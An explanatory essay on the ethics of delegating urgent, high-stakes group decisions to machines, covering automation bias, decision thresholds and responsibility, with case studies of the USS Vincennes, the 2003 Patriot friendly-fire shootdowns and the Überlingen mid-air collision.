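# The ethics of letting machines make urgent, high-stakes decisions for groups

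## What it means to hand a group's urgent decision to a machine

Warship crews, hospital trauma teams and military staffs sometimes have seconds or minutes to make a life-or-death decision, and they increasingly share that decision with software. The ethics of this practice draws on the philosophy of responsibility, law, and human-factors engineering, the study of how people work with machines. Much of its vocabulary predates artificial intelligence, because autopilots and alarm systems raised similar problems decades ago.

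In a hypothetical case, an ambulance brings a man to an emergency department after a motorcycle crash. His blood pressure is falling, and the team leader estimates that they have three minutes before his heart stops. A nurse calls out the readings while a radiographer scans his abdomen with ultrasound but cannot make out the picture. A surgeon and an anaesthetist stand ready. Software that combines the readings with the ultrasound image displays a recommendation to operate immediately for bleeding in the abdomen. The leader agrees, and the surgeon opens the abdomen but finds no blood there. The man was bleeding into his chest, and he dies.

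The team had less time than a proper check of the decision would take. Real trauma teams work under the same constraint. The review *Pre‐hospital transfusion of red blood cells. Part 2* includes a study of patients brought in by medical evacuation, in which 3% of those who received blood within 15 minutes of rescue died within a day, against 21% of those treated later. The study was observational and the early group had only two deaths, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but stopping to deliberate is also a risk.

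### Who makes a group's decision

A group decision is a choice that binds the people who make it or others, and that several people contribute to by supplying information, deliberating, approving or carrying it out. In the invented case, the nurse gathered information, the software interpreted it, the leader approved a conclusion she had not reached herself, and the surgeon acted on her approval without time to review it. Each did a recognisable job, but nobody weighed the whole question, so it is hard to name one person who made the decision.

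Real teams divide decisions among their members. In the operating room, according to *Non-technical skills and teamwork in trauma*, the surgical leader decides whether to operate, but the surgeon and anaesthesiologist decide together how to do it, because the anaesthesiologist has the measurements those decisions depend on. Radiographers interviewed for *Team behaviour in interprofessional collaboration during trauma alerts* described leaders who gave them both the decisions about imaging and the accountability for them. Delegating to a machine means giving it part or all of a decision that people would otherwise make. This resembles a trauma leader giving imaging decisions to a radiographer, except that the leader can question the radiographer, who can later answer for the choice.

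Emergencies encourage delegation because discussion takes time. Post et al. (2022) point out in *Participative or directive leadership behaviors for decision making in crisis management teams* that crisis teams need both speed and accuracy but struggle to achieve both. One option is to let a single leader decide. Ford, Menchine and colleagues (2016), in *Leadership and Teamwork in Trauma and Resuscitation*, reviewed 16 studies and concluded that directive leadership, where one person tells the others what to do, works best when injuries are severe or the team is inexperienced. When injuries were milder or the team was experienced, leaders got better results by letting colleagues decide.

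The case for a single decision-maker is weaker than it looks, though. Ford and colleagues also report that emergency physicians and surgeons who shared the lead agreed more often, and delivered care faster, than those who decided separately. *Interprofessional teamwork in the trauma setting* describes teams with solo leaders as having a clear chain of command but being more likely to perform unnecessary procedures. Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, found that under stress both leaders and members became more receptive to information from others. If that holds for information on a screen, a stressed team may be quicker to accept a machine's recommendations, good or bad.

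A team can also follow a fixed rule, such as a standard order in which to examine an injured patient. The people who wrote the rule deliberated before the emergency, so the team can act sooner, but the rule fits poorly in cases they did not foresee. Decision software applies rules or learned patterns, and it also collects and weighs the readings they apply to.

### Three degrees of delegation

Delegation comes in degrees, and three matter most for what follows:

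- **Advice:** the machine recommends, and nothing happens until a person agrees.
- **Veto:** the machine acts unless a person stops it.
- **Full delegation:** the machine acts and nobody has a chance to stop it.

In practice, advice and veto differ when everybody is too busy to respond, because a machine that only advises will then do nothing, while one that acts unless vetoed will go ahead.

Engineers use finer scales. *Automation*, a 2003 chapter of design rules from the US Federal Aviation Administration, reproduces a scale with ten levels. At the lowest level, the machine offers no assistance. The next four levels are forms of advice, ranging from a full list of options to an action that waits for approval. The sixth gives the user "a limited time to veto". The top four are forms of full delegation and differ in whether the user learns of the action afterwards.

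Everyday labels such as "in the loop" and "on the loop" are looser. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* defines a human "on the loop" as someone who oversees a system and may override it, which covers both a supervisor with an hour to think and one with a second. Smith (2016), in a law journal, calls casual talk of people "in the loop" or "in control" unhelpful because engineers, lawyers and the public understand it differently. Siewert, Wetherall and colleagues (2025) distinguish arrangements in which a person only monitors the system, acts once at the end, or interacts with it throughout.

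A group can also delegate different parts of a single decision to different degrees. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguish which functions to automate from how far to automate each. The trauma team's software only gave advice on whether to operate, but the team left the ultrasound reading almost entirely to it because no one in the room had a usable reading to check it against.

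### When a veto is only nominal

Whether a veto gives anyone control depends on how much time is available and how long a check takes. Suppose the trauma software starts a treatment unless someone presses a stop button. A proper check takes 60 seconds: 5 to notice the message, 15 to read it, 30 to repeat the scan and 10 to tell the leader. Suppose also that the software is wrong in 50 of 1,000 uses, and that a completed check catches nine errors in ten.

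If the team has 90 seconds, it stops 45 of the 50 wrong treatments, but in 10 seconds it cannot complete a single check. If it then lets everything through, all 50 errors reach patients. If it instead stops one treatment in ten on instinct, and the instinct has no connection with the facts, it blocks 5 wrong treatments and 95 right ones. The button still works, but the team has no way of telling errors from correct actions, so its veto is only nominal.

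A person with ten seconds to review a machine's decision may still spot a gross error, such as a treatment for the wrong patient, so a veto can stop some mistakes but not others. The reviewer has only the time that remains once the machine's output appears, and has to divide it among all the alerts. Three alerts in 90 seconds leave 30 seconds for each, half the time a check takes.

A machine's advice can become advice in name only in the same way. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee, quoted on openparliament.ca, used the term "quasi-automation" for procedures in which somebody looks at an automated decision for three to five seconds and marks it as a human decision. In the witness's view, human intervention is meaningful only if people have training, support and enough time to understand the decision.

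The FAA's rules give designers conflicting guidance on decisions that are both dangerous and urgent. Where uncertainty and risk are high, one rule recommends that automation go no further than suggesting an action. Another says that automation should not block a user's actions without a means of override, "unless there is not enough time for the user to make a decision". That exception would let automation block the user in an urgent case, even when the risk is high.

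### Automation bias

People also fail to use the time they do have. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking (a commission error) or to overlook what it does not report (an omission error). Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that this bias erodes a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system.

A machine that advises people can make them more accurate overall while leading them into errors they would otherwise avoid. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes 80 students who responded to 100 events in a simulated flight. Some of them had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions, but the gauges stayed correct throughout, and the students knew this. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced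 events on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it, and they followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. They still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses compared with 84.

Skitka's second experiment is more troubling for group decisions because adding a co-pilot who shared the monitoring made no difference to commission or omission errors. Telling participants that they must verify, or showing the word "Verify" beside each message, made no difference either. A lesson on automation bias cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors. The participants were students, and the co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems, but Skitka reports that the bias persisted in a parallel study with two-person crews of pilots.

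It is less clear whether time pressure makes the bias worse. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI estimate beside the image. Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. In 38 of the 560 aided judgements (about 7%), an expert who had correctly judged alone whether the share exceeded 25% got it wrong after seeing a wrong AI estimate. This rate was the same with and without the countdown, but under the countdown the mistakes were larger (28 percentage points off the true value, against 19) and experts relied more on the AI's estimate. Everyone did the unaided round first, so some of those 38 judgements might have changed on a second look even without the AI. Experts with AI help under the countdown still had a lower average error (12.2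 points) than experts working alone without a countdown (13.6).

Results on automation bias vary a good deal with who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found it and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, which is somewhat reassuring for trauma teams. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected an AI system's errors less often when doing so took extra effort, which a team with three minutes to decide cannot spare.

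### False alarms, misses and where to set the threshold

A warning system can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger. Most such systems compute a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold that somebody has to choose.

Take 1,000 invented patients, of whom 50 are bleeding internally and 950 are not, and one piece of software with three possible settings:

| Threshold | Bleeds caught | Misses | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
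|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 20 | 19 | 61% |
| Middle | 42 | 8 | 95 | 31% |
| Low | 48 | 2 | 285 | 14% |

Each row of the table shows the same software at a different threshold. Moving from the high threshold to the middle one avoids 12 missed bleeds and adds 76 false alarms, about 6 for each miss avoided. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one avoids 6 more misses and adds 190 false alarms, about 32 for each. A hospital that chooses the middle threshold is therefore treating one missed bleed as worse than about 6 false alarms but less bad than about 32, even if nobody there has said so. No measurement can show that this weighting is correct, because it depends on how bad an unnecessary operation is compared with an untreated bleed, which is a value judgement. Better software would improve every row, but unless it were perfect, somebody would still have to choose a threshold.

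The harm from a false alarm also depends on how much the group delegates. If the software only advises, a false alarm takes some of the team's attention, but software that acts by itself will act on the false alarm, which in air defence can mean shooting down an airliner.

The trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms is harder when the danger is rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 patients were bleeding, the middle setting would produce about 107 alarms, of which about 8 would be true. According to the FAA's chapter, users tend to ignore, mistrust or switch off alarms that are seldom true, so a threshold chosen to avoid missing dangers can lead users to miss them.

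### Being responsible, being blamed and being liable

Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility. The knowledge condition requires that a person knew, or should have known, what the act was likely to bring about. The control condition requires that the person could have acted otherwise and so affected the outcome. A person can meet either condition to a greater or lesser degree. Ignorance excuses only those who could not reasonably have known better, so it does not excuse a hospital that never asked how often its software makes mistakes.

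In the invented case, the two conditions, knowledge and control, were largely split between the leader and the committee that bought the software. The leader knew this patient and had the authority to refuse the recommendation, but had no time to find out whether it was wrong. The committee had most of the control over how the software would err, because it had chosen the threshold a year earlier. It had months to examine the error rates but knew nothing about this man.

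Being responsible means meeting the two conditions. People can blame someone who does not deserve it, often whoever stood closest to the harm. A person or organisation is legally liable when the law requires them to pay or accept a penalty. Many legal systems make employers pay for their staff's negligence, and manufacturers for defective products even without proof of carelessness, so a party that did nothing morally wrong can be liable. In the trauma case, a newspaper might blame the surgeon, a court might order the hospital to pay, and the person most responsible might be a committee member whom neither names. It is also possible that nobody meets both conditions, which philosophers call a responsibility gap.

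Could the machine itself be held responsible for the death? In *Machine Medical Ethics*, van Rysewyk and Pontier (2015) ask when machines should share praise or blame with people. In the same volume, Rob van den Hoven van Genderen argues that the law should treat machines as assistants to a human legal actor and not give them a person's full rights and obligations.

Institutions often keep a human overseer when they hand urgent decisions to a machine. According to the FAA's chapter, users must stay in command because they are ultimately responsible for the task. A design that leaves users responsible but gives them no time to exercise control defeats the purpose of this requirement. Goldenfein (2026), in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, finds several purposes for human overseers in the literature, including improving performance and locating responsibility, and notes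 that their value is hard to demonstrate. These purposes can also conflict. For example, giving a person ten seconds to veto a medical decision provides someone to hold responsible but gives the patient almost no protection.

The real cases, from missile crews to hospital wards, therefore raise two questions. The first is who is accountable for the outcome when the people involved had only partial knowledge and control. The second is what could justify handing the decision to a machine, given that people who keep it may be too slow or wrong more often than the machine.

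## Air-defence crews: the USS Vincennes in 1988 and the Patriot batteries in 2003

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people aboard. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, which are ground-based systems for shooting down missiles, destroyed two aircraft on their own side and killed three airmen. The ship's computers had tracked the airliner correctly, but the crew reported something else. The Patriot computers misclassified the aircraft as missiles. The details of both cases weaken the argument each seems to support on its own, which is to leave more to the machine in the first case and less in the second.

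### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

The fullest account of the Vincennes case is the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which Rear Admiral William Fogarty led. His team reconstructed events from the ship's data tapes, radio recordings and the crew's testimony. Because they were American officers investigating American sailors and had no access to the airliner's flight recorders, their account is much stronger on what happened inside the ship than in the cockpit.

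The Vincennes was already in a gun battle with small Iranian boats. Its helicopter had reported fire from them at 06:15 GMT, and at 06:43 the Vincennes and the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery began shooting at two groups of them. During the fight the Vincennes entered Iranian waters. The crew also had reasons to expect an attack from the air. Eight days earlier Iran had moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by airliners and military aircraft. Intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend. The year before, an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American warship, the USS Stark, by mistake.

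The Vincennes carried Aegis, a radar and computer system that tracks many targets at once and shows them as symbols on large screens. These screens could not show a target's current altitude, so a crew member had to select the target and read the figure from a small text display on his own console. The table compares what Aegis recorded with what people in the ship's combat information centre said or did. Distances are in nautical miles (nm).

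| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew said or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | New contact over Bandar Abbas, 47 nm away, at 900 ft | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | Contact closing and climbing past 4,000 ft | First radio warning |
| 06:50 | 34 nm, 6,160 ft | The identification supervisor announces a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 nm, 7,000 ft | The air-defence officer tells headquarters that the ship will fire at 20 nm; another officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
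| 06:52 | 20 nm, about 10,000 ft | The captain holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 nm, 11,230 ft, then 14 nm, 12,000 ft | Reports that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54:05 | About 12 nm, above 12,300 ft | The captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 nm, 13,500 ft | The first missile hits |

The aircraft climbed from take-off until the missile struck it.

The crew's first mistake was to identify the airliner as an Iranian F-14. Military and civil aircraft carry a transponder that answers a radio query with a code, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The airliner answered throughout with a code in Mode III, which all kinds of aircraft use. The identification supervisor reported a second code, in Mode II, that intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s, but Aegis never attached a Mode II code to the airliner. Fogarty traced the supervisor's report to a setting on his equipment, which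 accepted replies only from a chosen distance. The supervisor had set it to the distance of the Bandar Abbas airfield when the airliner took off and left it there for almost 90 seconds as the airliner flew on. Atmospheric conditions that day carried radio signals unusually far, so a military aircraft parked at the airfield could have sent the code.

Once somebody had said "F-14", the label spread quickly. An operator added it to the symbol on the large screen, and the air-defence officer passed it up the chain of command. The headquarters that approved the shot had no usable live data link to the ship, so it could not check the identification itself. One officer stood up and told the captain, Will Rogers, that the contact might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to show that he had heard. But the flight had left 27 minutes late, so the timetable in the combat centre was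 little help in identifying it.

The aircraft's failure to answer radio warnings also made it seem more hostile. Fogarty's team counted nine warnings, five of them on a military distress frequency. Some addressed an "Iranian fighter", and others an unidentified aircraft on a stated course and speed. Fogarty judged the wording ambiguous, and he thought the airline pilots, busy with the climb, were probably not listening to the civil distress frequency either.

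Rogers had permission to fire at 20 nm but waited because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. At about 15 nm, the tactical information coordinator, who relayed the air picture to the ship's commanders, began reporting on their shared voice circuit that the aircraft was descending and speeding up. Its speed was slowly increasing, but the coordinator's own display showed it climbing. The air-defence officer passed the report to Rogers without looking at the console in front of him, and later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had worked with and found reliable.

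Rogers was watching the boats. After one of the ship's two guns jammed, the tactical action officer had put the ship into a hard turn at high speed, and books and loose equipment were falling off the desks. Fogarty estimated that Rogers had three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, estimated that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

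### Why the crew reported a descent

Fogarty asked the Navy for medical advice, and it sent a psychiatrist and a physiologist. They suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which the coordinator, sure that he was watching an F-14 on an attack run, unconsciously distorted the incoming data under stress to fit that belief. This is plausible, but they arrived after the hearings had closed, already knew what error they had to explain, and had no measurements of the crew's stress at the time.

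Fogarty also listed more ordinary explanations. The coordinator might have called out distances that his listeners took for heights, or he might have swapped the two numbers when he read his display. Some of the testimony may rest on faulty memory. The air controllers' supervisor remembered the aircraft at 7,800 feet when it was six miles away. Fogarty concluded that it was at that height 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell towards the sea.

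The inquiry's timeline contains another clue that Fogarty did not pursue. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as number 4474. A minute later the ship's system switched to 4131, the number another American ship was using. At 06:51 a British destroyer, HMS Manchester, sent out the number 4474 for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away, and during the next minute a Vincennes operator called up 4474 for five seconds. The friendly aircraft was flying at 448 knots. Two of the Vincennes crew later remembered their target's speed as 445 and 450 knots, though the airliner was flying at about 380.

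Fogarty ruled out a mix-up between two aircraft that shared the number 4131, but somebody could still have read the data under the old number. The match in speeds could be a coincidence. If it isn't, the way the ships' computers reused numbers contributed to what the inquiry treated as human error.

The crew of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, watched the same aircraft. Two operators thought it was a flight carrying pilgrims to Mecca. They said they had told the officer in charge of the combat centre, who did not remember hearing it. The captain noted the aircraft's height as 11,000 feet and decided it was no threat, because it would not pass close to his ship, F-14s had little ability to attack ships, it was emitting no radar signals, and earlier flights had turned out harmless. He then turned his attention to an Iranian patrol plane.

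His judgement shows that a person could reach the right answer from the data available. But the Sides and the Vincennes were in situations too different for a good controlled comparison. Nobody was shooting at the Sides, the aircraft was not flying towards it, and its captain was assessing the danger to his own ship. The correct guess about a pilgrim flight also never reached the crew of the Vincennes.

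Fogarty recommended a study of stress aboard ships with such complex systems, and Crist proposed adding measures of stress to battle simulations. In the 1990s the Navy ran a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Its researchers found that experienced officers seldom compared options side by side. They mostly recognised a situation as one of a familiar kind, and when the evidence was confusing they built a story to explain it. This is quick and usually works, but it can fail when the first piece of the story is wrong, as it was aboard the Vincennes. The programme also trained teams to offer information before anyone asked for it and to review their own mistakes. Trained teams did better in simulated engagements, though these were much calmer than the real one on 3 July.

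### Clearing the crew

The official account at first repeated the crew's errors. On the day of the shooting, the Vincennes crew reported an aircraft at 7,800 feet and descending. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then told the public that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles an hour, outside its air corridor. All three claims were wrong, but they might have stood without the machine's recordings, because several witnesses sincerely remembered a descent.

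Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by anyone in the US Navy. Crowe agreed, and argued that Iran bore the main responsibility because it had let an airliner take off towards a gun battle. Iran's government said the Americans had acted recklessly and broken international law, as Wikipedia's *Iran Air Flight 655* recounts. The two governments reached a settlement in 1996.

Crist had wanted one officer to receive an administrative censure, but the Secretary of Defense directed that it "should be withdrawn", according to a memorandum that the US Department of Defense released with the name removed. As a result, nobody was formally punished. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* names a Commander Lustig as the officer whom the Pentagon faulted for not checking what he told the captain. The Navy later awarded Rogers the Legion of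 Merit for his entire time in command of the ship.

Informally, the operators were still blamed. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reports that naval leaders had feared for weeks that the inquiry would discredit Aegis, but that leaked findings put the fault on its operators. This resembles what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which people absorb the blame for a system they only partly control. The operators did make mistakes, but they were working with a screen that did not show altitude and an IFF set they had to re-aim by hand.

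The inquiry's own recommendations reflect this. Fogarty asked the Navy to consider showing height on the large screens and to find a way for the IFF setting to follow a selected target. Crowe wanted the screens to show the words "ascending" or "descending" as well. Fogarty also proposed that crews train with drones that imitate airliners, and that airliners climb to 25,000 feet before crossing the Gulf. Crist ordered a correction to the standing instruction under which crews labelled every aircraft coming out of Iran as an assumed enemy, but the rules on when to open fire did not change.

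### The Patriot batteries

Patriot batteries in Iraq were there to stop ballistic missiles. They were not generally tasked with shooting down aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmitters.

Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names the pilot and navigator as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. A nearby Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared on their radar display. The symbol indicated that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them, according to the British board of inquiry's findings in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004). The battery sent an IFF query and got no answer. The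 crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet.

The board identified a long chain of contributing causes. Patriot's software recognised hostile missiles by their flight path and other characteristics, including the absence of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from all over the world, and a Tornado coming down to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have reflected the weapons Iraq was known to have.

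The Tornado's IFF did not reply. It had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and some failures of this kind gave no warning in the cockpit. Another IFF mode might have helped, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, and its crew could not see the wider air picture.

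The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training covered generic threats and paid little attention to spotting false alarms. The British board called the crew "fully trained". FlightGlobal, citing US Central Command's separate inquiry, reports that the operators were newly trained, which could also be true, and that they had less than a minute to act while watching up to 50 tracks.

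The crew could have checked very little in a minute with that equipment, but they could have waited. The board believed that if they had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The second case is less well documented. On 2 April two Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White as he flew his F/A-18C back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, examined the war's friendly-fire incidents in a classified report. In the public summary, the panel wrote that Patriot had classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The Tornado was classified as an anti-radiation missile, so White's jet must have been the one classified as a ballistic missile. The panel also describes an American aircraft attacking a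 Patriot battery because the battery seemed to be an enemy one.

The panel found that IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in exercises, and that air-defence systems shared far less information than commanders assumed. It also criticised Patriot's "largely automatic" protocol and the Army's training of operators to trust the software. It thought this approach suited a heavy missile attack but not a war with nine engagements of enemy missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

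An accurate system can still be dangerous when real threats are rare. The batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. But they engaged only nine ballistic missiles, so friendly aircraft were two of the eleven targets in the panel's account, or 18%. The same effect made most alarms false in the invented hospital, where few patients were bleeding.

Neither inquiry blamed the soldiers who fired. The British board found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had complied with its rules of engagement, and FlightGlobal quotes the same conclusion from Central Command's inquiry. Caplin (2004), the British minister who reported to Parliament, stressed that the accident had no single cause. If the crew did what its rules and training required, any fault lay largely with the people who set the criteria, wrote the rules and deployed the battery without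 its radios.

Afterwards, the Royal Air Force planned to refit its Tornados with a newer IFF system. The commander who reviewed the British board's findings also called for a cockpit warning of every type of IFF failure and a test of each aircraft's IFF with a controller after take-off. The Defense Science Board asked for changes to Patriot's software, displays and training to give operators more control.

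### Does the Vincennes support more automation?

Fogarty came close to saying so when he gave his opinion that Rogers "might not have engaged" the aircraft if he had relied only on the data in the ship's computers. Fogarty's superiors disagreed about the most important part, the false report that the aircraft was descending. Crist thought the report may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still have attacked. Crowe had an interest in that conclusion, since he had publicly repeated the false report himself, but his point about altitude and range is sound.

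It also complicates the case for automation. Rogers gave investigators sixteen reasons for treating the contact as hostile. The reports of a military code and a descent were wrong. Other reasons were true: the aircraft was heading for the ship, it had not answered, and Iranian fighters had flown during an earlier sea battle. Aegis could measure an aircraft's course and speed but not its type, and the radar operators could not even judge the aircraft's size. Even with perfect readings, a computer programmed to weigh the true facts as Rogers did might also have fired.

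A lot would have depended on who wrote the instructions. One automatic rule on the Vincennes labelled contacts as enemies only if they flew above 55,000 feet and faster than 1,150 knots, and the airliner was far below both figures. A person had labelled it an assumed enemy, following the standing instruction about aircraft from Iran. If programmers had put that instruction into the software, it would have initially labelled every passenger flight out of Bandar Abbas an assumed enemy. Patriot's broad criteria for identifying missiles were the same kind of mistake.

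The case better supports automating the work of noticing. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens distinguish which functions to automate from how far to automate them. Software could have shown on the big screen whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, or flagged that the aircraft labelled an F-14 was not sending an F-14's code, while leaving the decision to fire with the captain. Most of the fixes Fogarty and Crowe proposed were of this type.

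A warning in front of everybody would have been harder to miss than a number on one console, but no one can say that it would have stopped the launch. The air-defence officer could have checked the correct height but did not, because a colleague had reported a different one. Skitka's students likewise overlooked correct gauges because a computer had told them something else. People under pressure may stop checking once a source they trust, whether a machine or a shipmate, has given them an answer.

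### Does Patriot support less automation?

The Defense Science Board recommended more human control, and SpaceNews summarised its view as that Patriot had too much autonomy. The British board used the word in a different sense when it wrote that the battery was operating "autonomously", meaning that the crew was working apart from its headquarters. The software classified the Tornado, but the crew launched the missile, so in the terms used for the trauma team, this was closer to advice than to full delegation. The Defense Science Board's public summary does not specify who or what fired at White.

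The Tornado's crew died even though people made the final decision. Those people had a minute to decide, based on an unanswered query and a symbol they had been trained to believe. Giving them more formal authority would have changed little, since they already had enough to hold fire. They lacked a reason to doubt the machine and an independent way to check it.

Some remedies would improve the software without reducing its role. Narrower criteria would have helped, and so might a rule that a contact must keep its missile-like path for some seconds before the software displays it as a missile. Waiting is risky, however, because a battery facing a real anti-radiation missile may not survive the delay. The public findings do not specify how long this crew could safely have waited. The Defense Science Board's summary mentions no anti-radiation missile fired at a Patriot during the war, which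 suggests that waiting would have added little risk in Iraq, though the crew could not have known that on the third night of the invasion.

Patriot crews also engaged all nine of the ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board counted eight interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles hurt anyone on the coalition side. This was a real achievement of a fast, largely automatic protocol, but it doesn't prove that the protocol had to be so automatic. The missiles were relatively slow, and crews with more say over each launch might have stopped them too. Nobody tested this, and such crews might not be able to stop dozens of missiles arriving together.

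The British and American summaries both omit the most useful number, which is how often the software labelled a friendly aircraft as a missile and the crew declined to fire. This may have happened often, since a senior RAF source told FlightGlobal that many coalition aircraft could have met Patriot's criteria. If the software made only two such errors in the whole war and crews fired both times, human review caught nothing, but if it made 200 and crews rejected 198, human review saved 198 aircraft and the case for keeping it would be very strong.

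## Machines whose orders are followed: aircraft collision avoidance and defibrillators

When two airliners come too close, a computer in each cockpit orders the pilots to climb or descend, and international rules require them to obey even if an air traffic controller has told them to do the opposite. When somebody collapses, a portable defibrillator checks whether an electric shock could restore the heartbeat, and the bystander using it can give a shock only if the device advises one. Few people object to either arrangement, but three airmen died after the Patriot crews had also learned to trust their software.

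### How two aircraft settle on opposite orders

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a last resort when flight planning and controllers fail to keep aircraft apart. The US Congress made it compulsory after mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986, and large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide now carry it.

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how TCAS works. It sends a radio query to the transponders of nearby aircraft. The delay before each reply gives the distance, and the reply contains the other aircraft's altitude. TCAS then projects both flight paths forward in straight lines. If this would bring the aircraft too close together too soon, a voice in the cockpit announces "traffic, traffic", so the pilots can look for the other aircraft and get ready. If the danger grows, the pilots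 hear a "resolution advisory", such as "climb, climb".

To choose the order, TCAS calculates the effect of a standard climb and a standard descent, assuming that the pilots take five seconds to react. It selects the direction that leaves the larger vertical gap, then the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that leaves enough room. In one example from Katz and colleagues, the aircraft need a gap of 400 feet. A descent at 1,500 feet a minute provides it, so TCAS does not order a faster one at 2,500.

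When two aircraft both carry TCAS, their systems must not choose the same direction. Each transponder has a unique numerical address, and the system with the lower number chooses first. It sends the other a message meaning "do not climb" or "do not descend", and the second system chooses from the remaining orders. The rule is arbitrary, but both computers can apply it instantly and get the same answer.

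In the terms used for the trauma team, TCAS usually only advises, since a pilot has to move the controls. Its authority comes from the rule that pilots must follow its instructions, which was unclear in 2002.

### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with nine crew and 60 passengers, most of them schoolchildren. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, on paths that crossed at right angles, and a control centre in Zurich was responsible for them. Germany's air-accident bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the events in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), using the flight recorders, radio and radar recordings, and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer.

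One controller was handling all the traffic while his colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. He was working at two screens with different radio frequencies, and a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen took up most of his attention. Work on the radar system had disabled the on-screen warning of approaching conflicts, and he did not know it was off. The direct telephone lines to neighbouring centres were also down. About two minutes before the collision, an automatic warning alerted a controller in Karlsruhe, who tried to telephone Zurich but could not get through.

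Fifty seconds before the collision, TCAS alerted both crews to nearby traffic. Seven seconds later, the Zurich controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly. They were just starting down when, about 36 seconds before the collision, TCAS ordered them to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend.

One of the five men in the Tupolev's cockpit, a copilot with no official duties on the flight, pointed out that TCAS was telling them to climb. The instructor in command replied, "He is guiding us down," meaning the controller. The copilot asked, "descend?" The pilot at the controls eased back slightly, but the controller, who had heard no acknowledgement, repeated his instruction, and the descent steepened. He also told the crew to look for the other aircraft on their right, when it was on their left. Eight seconds before the collision TCAS ordered a faster climb, and the copilot spoke up again.

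The Boeing's captain had obeyed TCAS from the start, including when it ordered a faster descent. The controller in Zurich had seen the Tupolev begin to descend and had turned back to the Airbus. When the Boeing's crew reported their manoeuvre 13 seconds before the collision, he missed the message because the Airbus was calling on his other frequency. Nobody noticed the conflict warning that had sounded in the control room. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people aboard died.

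Each aircraft had descended about 1,100 feet. If one crew had stayed level and the other had flown as it did, the aircraft would have missed each other by roughly that distance. The controller's instruction would have worked if the Boeing had ignored TCAS, and the TCAS orders would have worked if the Tupolev had ignored the controller. The crews needed to know whether to obey the controller or TCAS, and both had to make the same choice.

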